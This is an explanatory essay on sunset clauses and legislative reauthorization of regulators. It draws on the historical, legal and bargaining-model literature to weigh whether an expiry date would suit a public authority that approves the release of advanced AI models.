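# Sunset clauses and periodic reauthorization of regulators, and whether they would suit an AI approval authority

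## What a sunset clause is and what it can end

A sunset clause ends a law, agency, power or rule on a set date unless the legislature (or, for some rules, the agency) renews it. A reauthorization is a new legislative vote to continue an expiring agency or power, with or without changes. If the date passes without one, the agency or power lapses, and the legal effect is the same whether legislators intended the lapse or ran out of time. American legislatures have put expiry dates on tax cuts, surveillance powers, farm programmes and a ban on certain weapons, and from the 1970s many states put them on their regulatory agencies.

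People have argued about those agency clauses ever since. Supporters expect the deadline to make a regulator justify itself. Some critics fear that each renewal gives the regulated industry a chance to weaken its regulator, while others think renewal is a formality and the deadline adds little. The argument now applies to AI, because a government that sets up an approval authority (a public body whose permission a developer needs before releasing an advanced AI model) must decide whether to give it an end date.

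### When the legislature does nothing

If the legislature does nothing, a permanent law continues and a temporary law ends. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the law professor Jacob Gersen identifies this as the only formal difference between them, since a legislature can repeal a permanent law and extend a temporary one. The default at lapse is the legal position that applies if no bill passes. Political scientists call it the reversion point.

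The default matters because bills are hard to pass. In Congress, a bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and opponents can stop it at any of these stages. Suppose one chamber wants to keep an agency and the other wants to abolish it. The agency survives if its statute is permanent but ends if the statute expires this year, even if no legislator has changed position. Elbridge Gerry made the same point in the First Congress, during a debate on whether a law on import duties should expire. He argued that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block repeal. James Madison's proposal to include a date won.

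Gersen divides the political effort a law requires into enacting it and defending it afterwards. A temporary law is almost certainly easier to enact the first time. It is also easier to defend as the expiry date approaches, because opponents have little reason to try to repeal a law that will soon end by itself. In the expiry year it becomes harder to keep than a permanent law, because its supporters must pass a new bill, and passing a bill is harder than blocking one. Gersen finds no general answer to which kind of law takes more effort in total, but an expiry date does move both the effort and the decision to a later legislature, which may have other preferences. With a term of ten years or so, he expects interest groups to behave at first as though the law were permanent.

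A law's term also affects how much it is worth to those who gain from it. In Gersen's simplest case, a law yields a benefit *v* each year, and people value next year's benefit at a fraction δ of this year's. A law certain to last forever is then worth *v*/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, that law is worth 10*v*, and one certain to end after five years is worth about 4.1*v*. The difference is smaller for actual laws, because permanent ones might be repealed and temporary ones might be extended.

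### Five things that can expire

According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Sunset Commission* (2011), a legislature can set an expiry date for a programme's budget authority, the statute that founded an agency, or the agency's rules. It can also set one for a single power or for the authority to charge fees, and a lapse stops something different in each case.

When an agency expires, its work stops unless the legislature gives that work to someone else. In Texas, an abolished agency may continue business for up to a year to wind up its affairs, or another agency takes over its functions, according to *Sunset in Texas* (2023), a guide from the Sunset Advisory Commission, which reviews the state's agencies. Abolition does not require a vote. In Colorado, a legislative committee that wants to end an agency can introduce no bill and let the agency expire, as the Colorado General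 Assembly's *The Sunset Process* explains.

A sunset clause can end a single power and leave the agency that holds it in place. In 1978 Congress authorized the appointment of independent counsels, special prosecutors for cases against high officials, for an initial five years. It renewed the power several times before letting it lapse, but the Justice Department kept its ordinary power to prosecute. Lawmakers can limit the effects of a lapse with a savings clause, which keeps existing orders, approvals or duties in force for a time. The Bankruptcy Act of 1800 had a five-year term and a clause that let pending proceedings finish, though Congress repealed the act in 1803, before it was due to expire.

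Fee authority is an agency's legal power to charge the firms it regulates. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* (2026) treats it as a power to act that can have its own expiry date. When it lapses, the agency must stop charging, but its duties continue. James Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, notes that a shortage of money does not repeal an agency's legal obligations, and that an agency generally may not cover the shortage with money Congress provided for another purpose. A regulator funded by fees can therefore be legally required to do work it has no money for.

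A federal programme can usually continue after its authorization of appropriations expires. An enabling law creates the programme and sets out its work. Congress often adds an authorization of appropriations, which indicates how much it expects to spend on the programme over a limited number of years. The money comes from separate appropriations acts. House and Senate rules discourage members from funding a programme whose authorization has expired, but those rules govern only Congress's own proceedings, and Congress has often waived them.

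The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026), published in August, counted 1,447 authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began. The office matched 512 of them to 2026 appropriations worth $494 billion and found another 308 due to expire before the year ended. Its *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* had counted 1,264 expired authorizations, 183 fewer, but matched 491 of them to slightly more money, $516 billion.

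A federal programme can lawfully continue after its authorization of appropriations expires. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026) calls such programmes "zombie programs" and gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission as an example, but the nickname wrongly suggests that they should legally have ended. The legal question arose over two Social Security grant programmes that Congress created in 1999 to help disabled people into work. Their enabling provisions were permanent, but their authorizations of appropriations, which Congress extended three times, ran out in 2011. The Social Security Administration concluded that it had to stop the grants. That view had some support, since members of Congress had said that the programmes could not go on without renewal. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, disagreed. The Justice Department's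 Office of Legal Counsel agreed with the auditors in *Expiration of Authorizations of Appropriations for Social Security Administration Grant Programs* (2013), concluding that an agency with legal authority for a programme and appropriated money available for it may keep spending unless a statute forbids it.

A few statutes forbid funding without a separate authorization. Saturno regards these statutes as instructions from Congress to itself, which a later appropriation can override. But the Office of Legal Counsel cites a 2000 appeals court ruling that an appropriation alone was not enough for certain defence funds.

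When a rule expires, its requirements end but the agency and its statute remain, so the agency can write the rule again without the legislature's involvement. The Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, based on a 2023 survey, describes one arrangement in which a regulation expires seven years after its last substantive review unless the agency reissues it or checks it against current law and certifies the result.

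### A date alone, and a date with a review

Some sunset clauses set an expiry date without requiring anyone to evaluate the law first. The Sedition Act of 1798, for example, was to expire on 3 March 1801. The state laws of the 1970s combined the date with a sunset review, a formal evaluation of an agency before its expiry that advises the legislature whether to renew, change or abolish it. In *Federal Sunset Proposals*, Virginia McMurtry (2002) separates the two components, a threat of elimination that forces legislators to act and a framework for judging past performance.

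Common Cause, the public interest group that popularized sunset laws, called in its 1976 principles for automatic termination at regular intervals, such as every six or eight years. The principles, which Marcy Stephens reprints in *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982), also called for thorough studies before legislative committees took up an agency, and for safeguards against arbitrary termination. By Stephens's count of the laws that followed, ten states reviewed only regulatory agencies, fifteen also reviewed selected other agencies, and ten reviewed every agency that the legislature had created.

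Combining an expiry date with an evaluation makes the effect of the date hard to isolate. If an agency improves after a sunset review, the threat of expiry may have caused the improvement, but the evaluation may have too, and a legislature can order an evaluation without any threat.

### From temporary laws to sunset laws

Expiring laws are older than the United States. Gersen reports that by the mid-1770s most colonial legislatures had standing committees to report on temporary laws due for renewal. The Constitution limits army appropriations to two years, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in Federalist 26. He argued that legislators would have to reconsider the need for a standing army at least every two years and vote on it in front of their constituents, and that each vote would give the opposition a chance to warn the public. Gersen is not sure that Hamilton was right, because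 a temporary measure may be easier to pass initially and get less scrutiny at renewal.

Thomas Jefferson went much further in a 1789 letter to Madison, arguing that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years because no generation has the right to bind the next. Madison replied that nobody can tell where one generation ends and another begins, and that lobbying around each transition would bring instability and faction.

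The idea of setting expiry dates for regulators goes back at least to the New Deal. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, proposed to President Franklin Roosevelt that every agency should end within ten years of its creation. He wanted to prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates rather than the public. By Douglas's account, Roosevelt was delighted by the proposal but did not act on it.

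Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after the local chapter of Common Cause had tried with little success to reform the state's regulators by other means. Douglas feared regulators that were too friendly to industry, but the Colorado General Assembly complains in its *2021 Colorado Code* (2021) that agencies and rules have multiplied without enough oversight, and that regulatory agencies "tend to become unnecessarily restrictive". Both complaints can be true of one agency, since a licensing board that keeps newcomers out may be serving the practitioners already in the trade. But a reviewer who looks only for excessive restriction will not notice a regulator that has become too lenient.

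Texas followed in 1977. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?*, scandals had eroded public confidence in government at the time. By 1982, about 36 states had sunset laws by McMurtry's count, or 35 by Common Cause's, though many later gave them up.

Congress never passed a general sunset law. Senator Joseph Biden introduced the first bill in July 1975, and a bill from Senator Edmund Muskie came closest to passing. On 11 October 1978 the Senate voted 87–1 for Muskie's bill, which would have required Congress to review most federal programmes at least once every ten years. A committee had exempted regulatory functions in 1977, but the full Senate voted to include 16 major regulatory agencies. Senate leaders had also feared that a veto or a filibuster could end a spending programme at its renewal date, so Muskie added a procedure for funding such a programme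 for one more year. The House took no action on the bill. In 1980 a Senate committee removed automatic termination from a new version, which never reached the floor.

Later bills borrowed the Texas model of a review commission. The Justice Department objected to one of them in 1998, arguing that it breached the separation of powers by letting a commission of eight members of Congress and four people appointed by congressional leaders set the timetable for abolishing agencies. The current bill is *H.R. 489* (2025). The National Taxpayers Union, which supports it, says in *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* that a 13-member commission would review every agency at least once every 12 years. CongressDocket's bill-tracking page, *Federal Agency Sunset Commission Act of 2025* (2025), showed no action by June 2026 beyond referral to committee in January 2025.

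### The question for a regulator

Douglas's remedy depends on the unstated assumption that the legislators who vote on renewal are less open to the industry's influence than the regulator is. If so, a deadline lets them correct a regulator captured by the industry. If not, it gives firms that could not sway a sound regulator a scheduled chance to ask legislators to weaken it.

Whether a sunset clause suits an approval authority depends heavily on which rules remain if the authority lapses. If the ban on releasing unapproved models ends with the authority, developers who dislike the regulator need only delay the renewal bill. If the ban outlasts the authority, no one can approve new models, so developers cannot lawfully release them and need the bill to pass.

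## The case that expiry disciplines a regulator

A legislature votes on agencies' budgets every year but rarely revisits the laws that give agencies their powers, which stay in force even without review. Muskie (1977), introducing the *Sunset Act of 1977*, complained that Congress conducted oversight "in a hit-or-miss fashion". This early version of his bill would have ended funding for nearly every federal programme after five years unless Congress reauthorized it. Neither chamber could have taken up a reauthorization until a committee had reported on the whole programme, because Muskie thought that existing reviews often covered only the increase in spending. He had cut the review requirements from four steps to one after other senators called those in his previous bill too burdensome.

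Supporters of expiry dates agree with Muskie that legislators should have to look again, but their reasons differ, and each depends on different facts.

### A vote in front of the voters

Hamilton's *The Federalist 26* (1787) defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding as a better safeguard than a ban on peacetime armies. Two states had declared that such armies "ought not" to exist, but Hamilton expected a legislature facing a real or supposed emergency to treat those words as advice and ignore them. The funding limit would force legislators to hold a new public vote.

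Hamilton relied on the opposition party and the state legislatures, which were suspicious of the federal government, to warn the public if they saw anything improper. He also thought an army large enough to threaten liberty would take years to build, so anyone plotting to build one would have to win repeated votes in Congress while elections kept changing its membership.

Gersen restates this last point in terms of majorities. A permanent statute that raises military spending by 10 per cent a year produces the same spending as a series of one-year statutes that each raise it by 10 per cent. But the series needs a new majority every year instead of just one at the start. If the policy harms the public, those repeated majorities should be harder to assemble. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven, because if a policy is so plainly harmful that the opposition can rouse voters against it, a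 later legislature might well repeal it even if it had no expiry date.

An expiry date does at least put a subject on the agenda. Gersen reports that in 1992 expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs. But Hamilton's alarm also depends on people paying attention, and a state licensing board is much less conspicuous than an army. The economists Baugus and Bose (2015) observe in *Sunset Legislation in the States* that few people outside special-interest groups are likely to take the trouble to learn about such boards. When a board comes up for renewal, the people most likely to notice are those it licenses. An authority that approved advanced AI models would probably attract more public attention, which makes Hamilton's argument stronger for it than for most of the agencies that states have put under sunset laws.

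### Taking back power given away too loosely

The political scientist Theodore Lowi wanted laws to have expiry dates because he thought Congress wrote vague statutes that gave agencies power without clear instructions. People then settle the meaning of such a law by bargaining, which favours interests that are rich, well organized and specialized. In 1969 Lowi proposed a "tenure of statutes" act, an idea that Common Cause later took up and renamed "sunset". He wanted the approaching expiry date to force Congress to revise the statute, and ten years of experience with the law to guide the new wording.

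In *Lowi's Intent and the Origin of Sunset*, a letter from early in Barack Obama's presidency, Lowi complained that reformers had kept the expiry dates but lost interest in rewriting the statutes. He had wanted clearer law, but they wanted a smaller and more efficient government. His example of a bad statute was the bailout law, which let the Treasury secretary spend hundreds of billions of dollars with no guidelines.

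Even a carefully drafted grant of power can go out of date. In *Delegation and Time*, the law professors Adler and Walker (2020) argue that agencies use old statutes for purposes the enacting Congress never foresaw or the present Congress would not support. Congress seldom updates its laws, so agencies stretch the ones they have. Adler and Walker want Congress to return to regular reauthorization and to add expiry dates where Congress needs prompting. Pierce (2020), replying to them, shares the concern and extends it to powers Congress has given the president, such as those in trade and emergency statutes.

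Adler argues on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, that expiry makes reform easier in practice. An expiring statute guarantees that there will be a bill to amend, and legislators can amend a bill already moving through Congress far more easily than they can start a reform from nothing. He and Walker nevertheless resist a general sunset law and accept that mandatory renewal may do more harm than good for some regulatory programmes.

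Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law applies the argument to AI. His *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* gives the example of a rule that drivers must place warning triangles on the road near a stopped lorry. The rule made sense when every lorry had a driver, but a driverless one might have to carry a person just to put out the triangles. Similarly, a law that decided which AI models need approval based on how much computing power was used to train them would need revision once developers could build equally capable models with less.

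Frazier concedes that practice has often fallen short of this theory. Legislators may win over a bill's opponents by promising a faithful review later, and then make the law permanent after a poor one. A vague clause can also leave firms unsure how far to adapt to a law that may soon end. He proposes writing clear evaluation criteria into the law and having independent researchers, such as those at university law centres, apply them.

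All of these arguments depend on the legislature revising the statute when it renews it. The federal record is mixed. Gersen notes that Congress made extensive changes when it reauthorized the Superfund law on toxic waste sites in 1986, but that it has renewed other programmes by changing only the expiry date, which would achieve none of what Lowi wanted.

### Deciding again with better information

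Legislators who act on a new problem often know little about it, so their first decision has a good chance of being wrong. By the renewal date they should know at least as much, and usually more. Gersen argues that deciding in stages therefore improves the odds of choosing the best policy. The argument applies to questions with a correct answer, such as how often a safety test misses a dangerous product. Deciding in stages does not help when legislators agree on the facts but want different things.

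Better information helps only if legislators use it. They may think less carefully about a law because it is temporary, and they may ignore the evidence when the law comes up for renewal. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no influence on hiring. But it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen also points out that if the first decision was right, a second vote wastes effort and gives opponents a ready-made chance to end a good policy.

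The amount of wasted effort depends on the length of the term. Suppose a permanent law takes 10 units of political effort to pass, and a temporary one takes 7 now and 7 again at renewal. If legislators discount future effort by a factor of 0.9 a year, a renewal three years away counts as about 5.1 units today, so the temporary law takes 12.1 in total. A renewal ten years away counts as only 2.4, for a total of 9.4. These sums leave out later renewals and the effort of defending either law between votes, but they show why very short terms are likely to take a lot of effort.

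Gersen's presumption in favour of temporary laws is strongest for newly recognized risks. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can recall an example, so a recent disaster can make them overestimate the chance of another. Legislators then face pressure to act before they know much. A temporary law lets them respond without making a lasting commitment. An exaggerated fear, though not corrected by the law itself, then has time to fade before legislators decide whether to keep the policy.

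Gersen adds that the public may have worried too little before the disaster, in which case a strong reaction may be right. An expiry date is then riskier, because justified fear can also fade. If a legislature creates an AI approval authority after a serious accident and the authority prevents further accidents, voters may have forgotten why they wanted it by the renewal date.

Expiry could also make firms more honest. Legislators often depend on an industry for information about its own business. A firm that needs only one favour can mislead them and leave, but one that must return in five years risks punishment if its earlier claims prove false. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors fund projects in stages and can abandon one that disappoints.

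Gersen's own test case gave this idea little support. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers asked Congress for a federal guarantee against losses from terrorism. They testified that terrorism was uniquely uninsurable and that private markets could readily cover natural disasters. In fact, American insurers had relied on government help with natural disasters for decades and had sought a similar guarantee for them in the three previous Congresses. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 was to last only three years, so the insurers knew they would be back before Congress, yet their testimony was still incomplete. Gersen calls this "something of an embarrassment" for that part of his theory. Congress did reconsider the programme when it came up for renewal in 2005, raising the losses needed to trigger federal payments and setting another expiry date.

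A temporary law can also distort the evidence that legislators later rely on. If firms expect a law to lapse, they may put off the expensive changes it requires. Legislators then see poor results and may end a law that would have worked if firms had believed it was permanent. Gersen therefore expects temporary laws to be more informative when the new evidence, such as scientific research, does not depend on how firms respond to the law. For an AI approval authority, research on what models can do would meet that condition better than figures on developers' spending on compliance.

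### What a captured statute is worth

Supporters can use Gersen's valuation formula to argue that expiry makes capture less attractive. Suppose a statute is worth $100 million a year to an industry because it keeps out competitors. With the same discount factor of 0.9 a year, it is worth $1,000 million today if it is certain to last forever. If it is certain to end after five years, it is worth 100 + 90 + 81 + 72.9 + 65.6, or about $410 million. A rational industry would therefore pay less than half as much for the five-year statute, in campaign money or other support, and would not seek it if winning it cost more than $410 million.

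In practice, neither renewal nor repeal is certain. The next table adds the chance of each to the formula, assuming that renewal costs the industry nothing.

| The statute | Value today, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Certain to end after 5 years | 410 |
| Certain to end after 12 years | 718 |
| Permanent, with a 5 per cent chance of repeal each year | 690 |
| 5-year term, with an 80 per cent chance of each renewal | 776 |
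| Certain to last forever | 1,000 |

The five-year statute loses most of its discount relative to a permanent one if the industry expects it to be renewed. With an 80 per cent chance of each renewal, it is worth more than a permanent statute with a small annual risk of repeal. Expiry reduces the value of a favour only if renewal is in real doubt or expensive, and if renewal is expensive, legislators might sell the same favour repeatedly.

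Expiry also makes good laws less valuable. If a regulator's protection is worth $100 million a year to consumers, a five-year term cuts its value to them by the same proportion and gives them less reason to fight for it in the first place. Gersen also warns that temporary statutes, because they cost less to lobby for, may attract smaller interest groups that could not have afforded to seek a permanent one. Total lobbying for favours could then rise even though each favour costs less.

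### A bargaining tool against the executive

Baugus and Bose started with the hypothesis that legislators use sunset reviews mainly to collect donations and support from worried interest groups. They ended up explaining the reviews as a way for legislatures to control agencies that the governor's administration runs. A legislature creates an agency, but the agency drifts towards what the governor wants. The legislature can threaten to cut the agency's budget, but if the agency is a small part of a large department, that may mean cutting the whole department's budget, and few people will believe the threat. Most state legislatures are also part-time. Baugus and Bose count only three states where legislators work full time and receive a full-time salary.

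An expiry date gives the legislature bargaining power over a governor who is satisfied with a regulator. Suppose a regulator's strictness can range from 0 to 10. The legislature wants 4, the governor wants 8, and the agency has settled at 8. If the agency's statute is permanent, the governor can veto a bill that would move it back to 4. If the statute is about to expire, the governor also needs a bill, and may accept 5 or 6 to keep the agency. The legislature can use an expiry date this way on one agency without changing the rest of the department.

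This bargaining works only if the governor believes that the legislature would let the agency expire. Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 recent reviews in 11 states and found that 104 of them, or 21 per cent, ended in termination. Most of those were in Ohio, which reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. In the other ten states the share was about 11 per cent. Texas also let its dental licensing board lapse after the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted. But the loss of a minor committee is weak evidence that a legislature would risk losing a major safety regulator.

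Carl Parker, a Texas state senator whom Baugus and Bose quote, said legislators had little chance of getting answers from an agency unless it needed their votes to survive.

Expiry, as Baugus and Bose describe it, moves an agency towards whatever the legislature wants. In the numerical example it made the regulator more lenient because the legislature was the more lenient side, and it would have made the regulator stricter if the preferences had been reversed. A summary of their study from its publisher, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, also presents sunset reviews as a protection against special interests that influence agencies through the executive. That follows only if those interests have less influence over legislators than over the executive, the same assumption Douglas made in the 1930s. Baugus and Bose did not measure donations or lobbying around renewal dates, so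 their study cannot confirm that assumption.

### Evidence that would support the case

If expiry disciplines regulators, we should expect legislatures to make substantive changes to statutes when they renew them, based on what reviewers found about the agency's work. Agencies that reviewers judged useless or captured should lose powers more often than those they praised. We should also expect legislatures to strengthen weak regulators at renewal as well as restrain overbearing ones. If the changes consistently matched what the regulated firms had asked for, the expiry date would be helping those firms and not the public.

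The most useful comparison would be between similar agencies that go through the same review, only some of which expire if the legislature does nothing. If the agencies facing expiry improved more, that would be good evidence that the expiry date itself helps. Comparing whole states provides weaker evidence, because states with sunset laws differ from the others in many ways.

Gersen's arguments need separate evidence. If they are right, legislatures will scale back emergency laws when a risk proves smaller than feared, and keep or strengthen them when it does not. A legislature that lets both kinds of law lapse once public attention has moved on is not learning from the delay. Industries will also spend less to win favours that expire than to win permanent ones, and will lose expiring favours at renewal more often than other industries lose permanent ones through repeal.

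## The case that renewal deadlines favour lobbyists and blockers

Critics of expiry dates expect legislators to use renewal votes to collect money from the groups that need the renewal, rather than to judge the regulator on its merits. They also expect anyone who can stop the bill to demand concessions for letting it pass. These concessions change what the regulator can do, whereas donations may only secure its survival.

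### Collecting at every deadline

Economists use "rent" to mean income that people gain through politics instead of earning it in a market. In the usual account, firms seek rents; milk producers, for example, might pay politicians to let them fix prices. The law professor McChesney (2002), in *“Pay to Play” Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform*, argues that firms make many of their political payments to avoid harm, not to win favours. Legislators engage in "rent extraction" when they get money or support from interest groups by threatening to harm them or to let a benefit expire.

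McChesney's example is a proposed tax of $1 on each six-pack of beer, which would cut brewers' profits by raising the price and reducing sales. If the brewers expected to lose, say, $300 million, they would be better off paying politicians any smaller sum to drop the proposal. The tax would go to the Treasury, but these payments would go to politicians' campaigns, so legislators may gain more from the threat than from the tax. Even if the tax is dropped, the brewers end up poorer than if nobody had proposed it. They may also invest less in future, because they rely on those profits to recover the cost of plant and equipment.

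Beneficiaries of a law, such as brewers, will pay to keep it only if they believe legislators might end it. Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that legislators can make this threat more convincingly when a law is due to expire than when it is permanent, because they can end an expiring law by doing nothing. Its beneficiaries therefore have to offer more to keep it.

Her main evidence comes from "tax extenders", tax breaks that Congress enacts for a short term and then repeatedly renews. In 1995 a lobbyist described telling a client that a permanent extension was a long shot and that even six months would be lucky, then striking a deal in Congress for a full year. The delighted client would sign on for another year. When a staffer asked one member of Congress why the tax breaks were not permanent, the member replied, "I'd lose all my friends!" The member explained that nobody would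 visit or do favours if they didn't have to come back every year to ask for renewal.

Limits on campaign donations strengthen the incentive to use short terms. In the 1980s, a political action committee, which collects and distributes campaign money for an interest group, could give a congressional candidate at most $5,000 per election. A committee grateful for a permanent tax break could give $5,000 in the next election. If the tax break came up for renewal before each of five elections, the committee had a reason to give $25,000 in all. Kysar adds that members of the House could expect to still be in office to receive the later donations, since about 95 per cent of those seeking re-election over the previous two decades had won.

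An expiring favour is worth less to its holder than a permanent one, as Gersen's formula shows, but a firm that doubts a 20-year promise may still prefer to pay for two years at a time. *On the Accelerating Rate and Decreasing Durability of Tax Reform* (Doernberg and McChesney, 1987) treats a tax law as a contract between legislators and a private interest. The legislator may break the bargain or lose office before the benefits arrive, and a longer bargain may require the agreement of more people.

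The tax evidence fits rent extraction, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Under congressional budget rules, a tax cut that ends early has a lower official cost, which makes it easier to pass. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, argues that legislators used expiry dates to get round those rules and enact what were really permanent tax cuts. On that account, the chance to collect from lobbyists resulted from the expiry dates but need not have been the reason for them. Kysar also stresses the budget rules. Fewer than two dozen tax provisions were due to expire in the early 1990s, but by 2010 a congressional list of provisions due to expire in the years to 2020 had 251 entries.

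The two explanations are hard to separate in individual cases. In his 2011 budget, President Obama proposed making the research tax credit permanent, after nearly three decades of renewals. Senate Republicans asked him to extend and improve it instead. Kysar takes their request as a sign of how lucrative the renewals were, but a permanent credit would also have had a higher official cost.

### Who would pay to renew a regulator

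Firms that hold a tax break know they will lose money if it lapses, and they can organize to pay for its renewal. When a regulator lapses and its rules end too, the main losers are the people it protected, who are numerous and mostly unorganized, and who each have only a small stake. The regulated firms may still give legislators money, but in return for weaker terms or no bill at all. Kysar expects legislators to collect from both sides as an expiry date approaches, though the two sides of a dispute over regulation are unlikely to have equal funds.

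But if the ban on unapproved AI models outlasts the authority, developers need the renewal as much as the holders of a tax break do, and legislators could demand a great deal in return. Keeping the ban in force best protects the public during a lapse, but it may also let legislators demand the most from developers.

### Bargaining under the threat of a lapse

The standard model of bargaining over a default comes from local spending referendums. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, describe an "agenda setter", an official such as a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget and alone can propose one. Voters can only accept or reject the proposal, and if they reject it, spending goes to a level already fixed by law.

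Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $10 million on schools and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejection leaves the schools with $8 million, the voter will approve at most $12 million. If rejection leaves them with nothing, the voter will approve as much as $20 million. The official proposing the budget therefore gets more money when rejection would leave the schools with less, even though the official would dislike a budget of zero more than anyone.

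Romer and Rosenthal also imagine a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one.

Romer and Rosenthal then applied the model to the sunset bills before Congress in the 1970s, which were meant to eliminate unnecessary programmes. They warned that the threat of a zero budget could help an agency whose work most legislators wanted to continue. If agencies kept control of the proposals, and committees overloaded with reviews stopped examining them closely, legislators might approve larger budgets to avoid a lapse. They thought a default budget above zero would control spending better in important areas.

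They warned about agencies gaining too much from expiry, whereas the usual fear about regulators is that industry gains. In both cases, the result depends on who makes the offer and how badly the other side would fare by refusing it.

Oregon provided a test of whether the default matters. School districts there could spend only a limited amount without voter approval, based on a 1916 figure that grew by 6 per cent a year. In many districts this amount was so low that rejection would have left them with little or no money from the levy. In 1987 the state introduced a "safety net" that set the default at no less than the previous year's spending. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) compared budgets before and after the change and reported that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

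This is good evidence that a harsh default gives bargaining power to whoever controls the proposal. It is weaker evidence of how much power a legislative leader would gain, because legislators, unlike voters in a referendum, can amend a bill, trade votes and offer alternatives.

### A sound regulator and a captured one

Suppose the strictness of AI regulation runs from 0, meaning no regulation, to 10, meaning nobody may release a model. A majority of the legislature wants 6 and writes the bill. A blocker wants 2 and can veto the bill. The blocker could be a president, a second chamber or a minority large enough to stop a vote. Each side prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal and accepts any offer that is no worse for it than the default.

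A permanent law at 6 stays at 6, because the majority already has what it wants and the blocker cannot change the law alone. Now suppose the law expires and expiry means 0. The blocker's ideal is 2, so it will accept any bill up to 4, which is no further from its ideal than 0 is. The majority therefore proposes 4, and a sound regulator falls from 6 to 4.

Next, suppose the law is at 2 because industry influenced an earlier legislature. If the law is permanent, it stays at 2 because the blocker vetoes every attempt to strengthen it. If it expires to 0, the blocker will again accept up to 4, so the law rises from 2 to 4.

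If expiry would move policy to 10, a blocker whose ideal is 2 will accept the majority's ideal of 6, which is 4 points away instead of 8. The majority then gets the policy it wants whether the old law was sound or captured.

These results depend on who writes the bill. If the blocker writes it and expiry means 0, the blocker proposes 2. The majority wants 6 but accepts 2 because it is closer to 6 than 0. If expiry means 10, the blocker can still propose 2, since 2 and 10 are both 4 points from what the majority wants. The table lists all the outcomes.

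| Old law | Who writes the bill | Permanent law | Expiry means 0 | Expiry means 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, at 6 | Majority | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Captured, at 2 | Majority | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Sound, at 6 | Blocker | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Captured, at 2 | Blocker | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When a law is due to expire, both sides compare the new bill with what will happen if it fails, so the strictness of the old law no longer affects the result. If the majority writes the bill and expiry would reduce strictness to 0, the same clause hurts a sound regulator and helps to repair a captured one. The judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Kysar cites, objected that expiry dates merely transfer the advantage of legislative inertia to opponents of regulation. His objection fits the sound regulator in the example, but inertia had been protecting the captured law from the majority.

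Oregon's tax breaks show how expiry dates can help a majority reverse a favour. According to the Oregon Center for Public Policy's *Tax Code Sunsets and the Dawn of Majority Rule*, a small minority in either chamber could block attempts to cut back a permanent tax break. In 2009 the legislature voted to add expiry dates to all the tax credits that lacked them. A simple majority could then scale back a credit from its expiry date. Because the credit would otherwise lapse, its defenders needed a new law to keep it and could no longer rely on blocking one.

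People who hold a permanent benefit seem to recognize the danger of having it reviewed. Kysar reports that interest groups successfully lobbied to remove tax breaks from the review that the proposed Sunset Act of 1977 would have required, and that a group of senators criticized the omission.

If there was no regulation before the law in this example, a blocker that wanted 2 would have accepted no more than 4. The law could have passed at 6 only if the blocker wanted at least 3 at the time. An accident might have made it want that much regulation for a while, and by the renewal date it might want 2 again. A permanent law would have kept regulation at 6.

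Whoever designs the clause cannot know whether the regulator will be sound or captured by industry when the law expires. Suppose the designer wants a strictness of 6, the majority will write the renewal bill, and expiry would reduce strictness to 0. An expiring law will end up at 4, which is 2 points too lenient. A permanent law will be right if the regulator remains sound and 4 points too lenient if it is captured. If harm rises in proportion to the shortfall, an expiring law is better only when the chance of capture is more than one half. If harm rises with the square of the shortfall, so that a very weak regulator is much worse than a slightly weak one, an expiring law is better when the chance of capture is more than one quarter.

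A less damaging default can produce a worse result. Suppose a lapse leaves a voluntary testing scheme in place, equivalent to a strictness of 2. That is exactly what the blocker wants, so it will veto anything stricter and the regulator will end up at 2. If the lapse had left no regulation at all, the regulator would have ended up at 4. This follows Romer and Rosenthal's model, in which the agenda setter gains more when the default is worse for the other side.

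### What the example assumes

Like Romer and Rosenthal's model, the example assumes a single vote in which one side makes a final offer and each side knows what the other wants. If both sides can make offers, they could settle anywhere between 2 and 4 with expiry at 0, and anywhere between 2 and 6 with expiry at 10. If either side misjudges how far the other will go, the deadline may pass without a deal, and the regulator lapses even though both sides would have preferred a compromise.

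The power to write the bill is therefore valuable, and a clause that sets only the expiry date does not decide who will have it. Gersen notes that an expiring statute gives a later committee chair a ready-made chance to influence its terms. If that chair wants a weaker regulator and the rest of the legislature cannot amend the bill, the last two rows of the table apply, and a strict default does not protect those who want strong regulation.

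Both sides must also believe that the default will take effect. A legislature that would never tolerate a halt to all AI releases cannot use the prospect of one to pressure a blocker into agreeing. If everyone expects a short extension at the last minute, the real default is the existing law, and a law with an expiry date works much like a permanent one.

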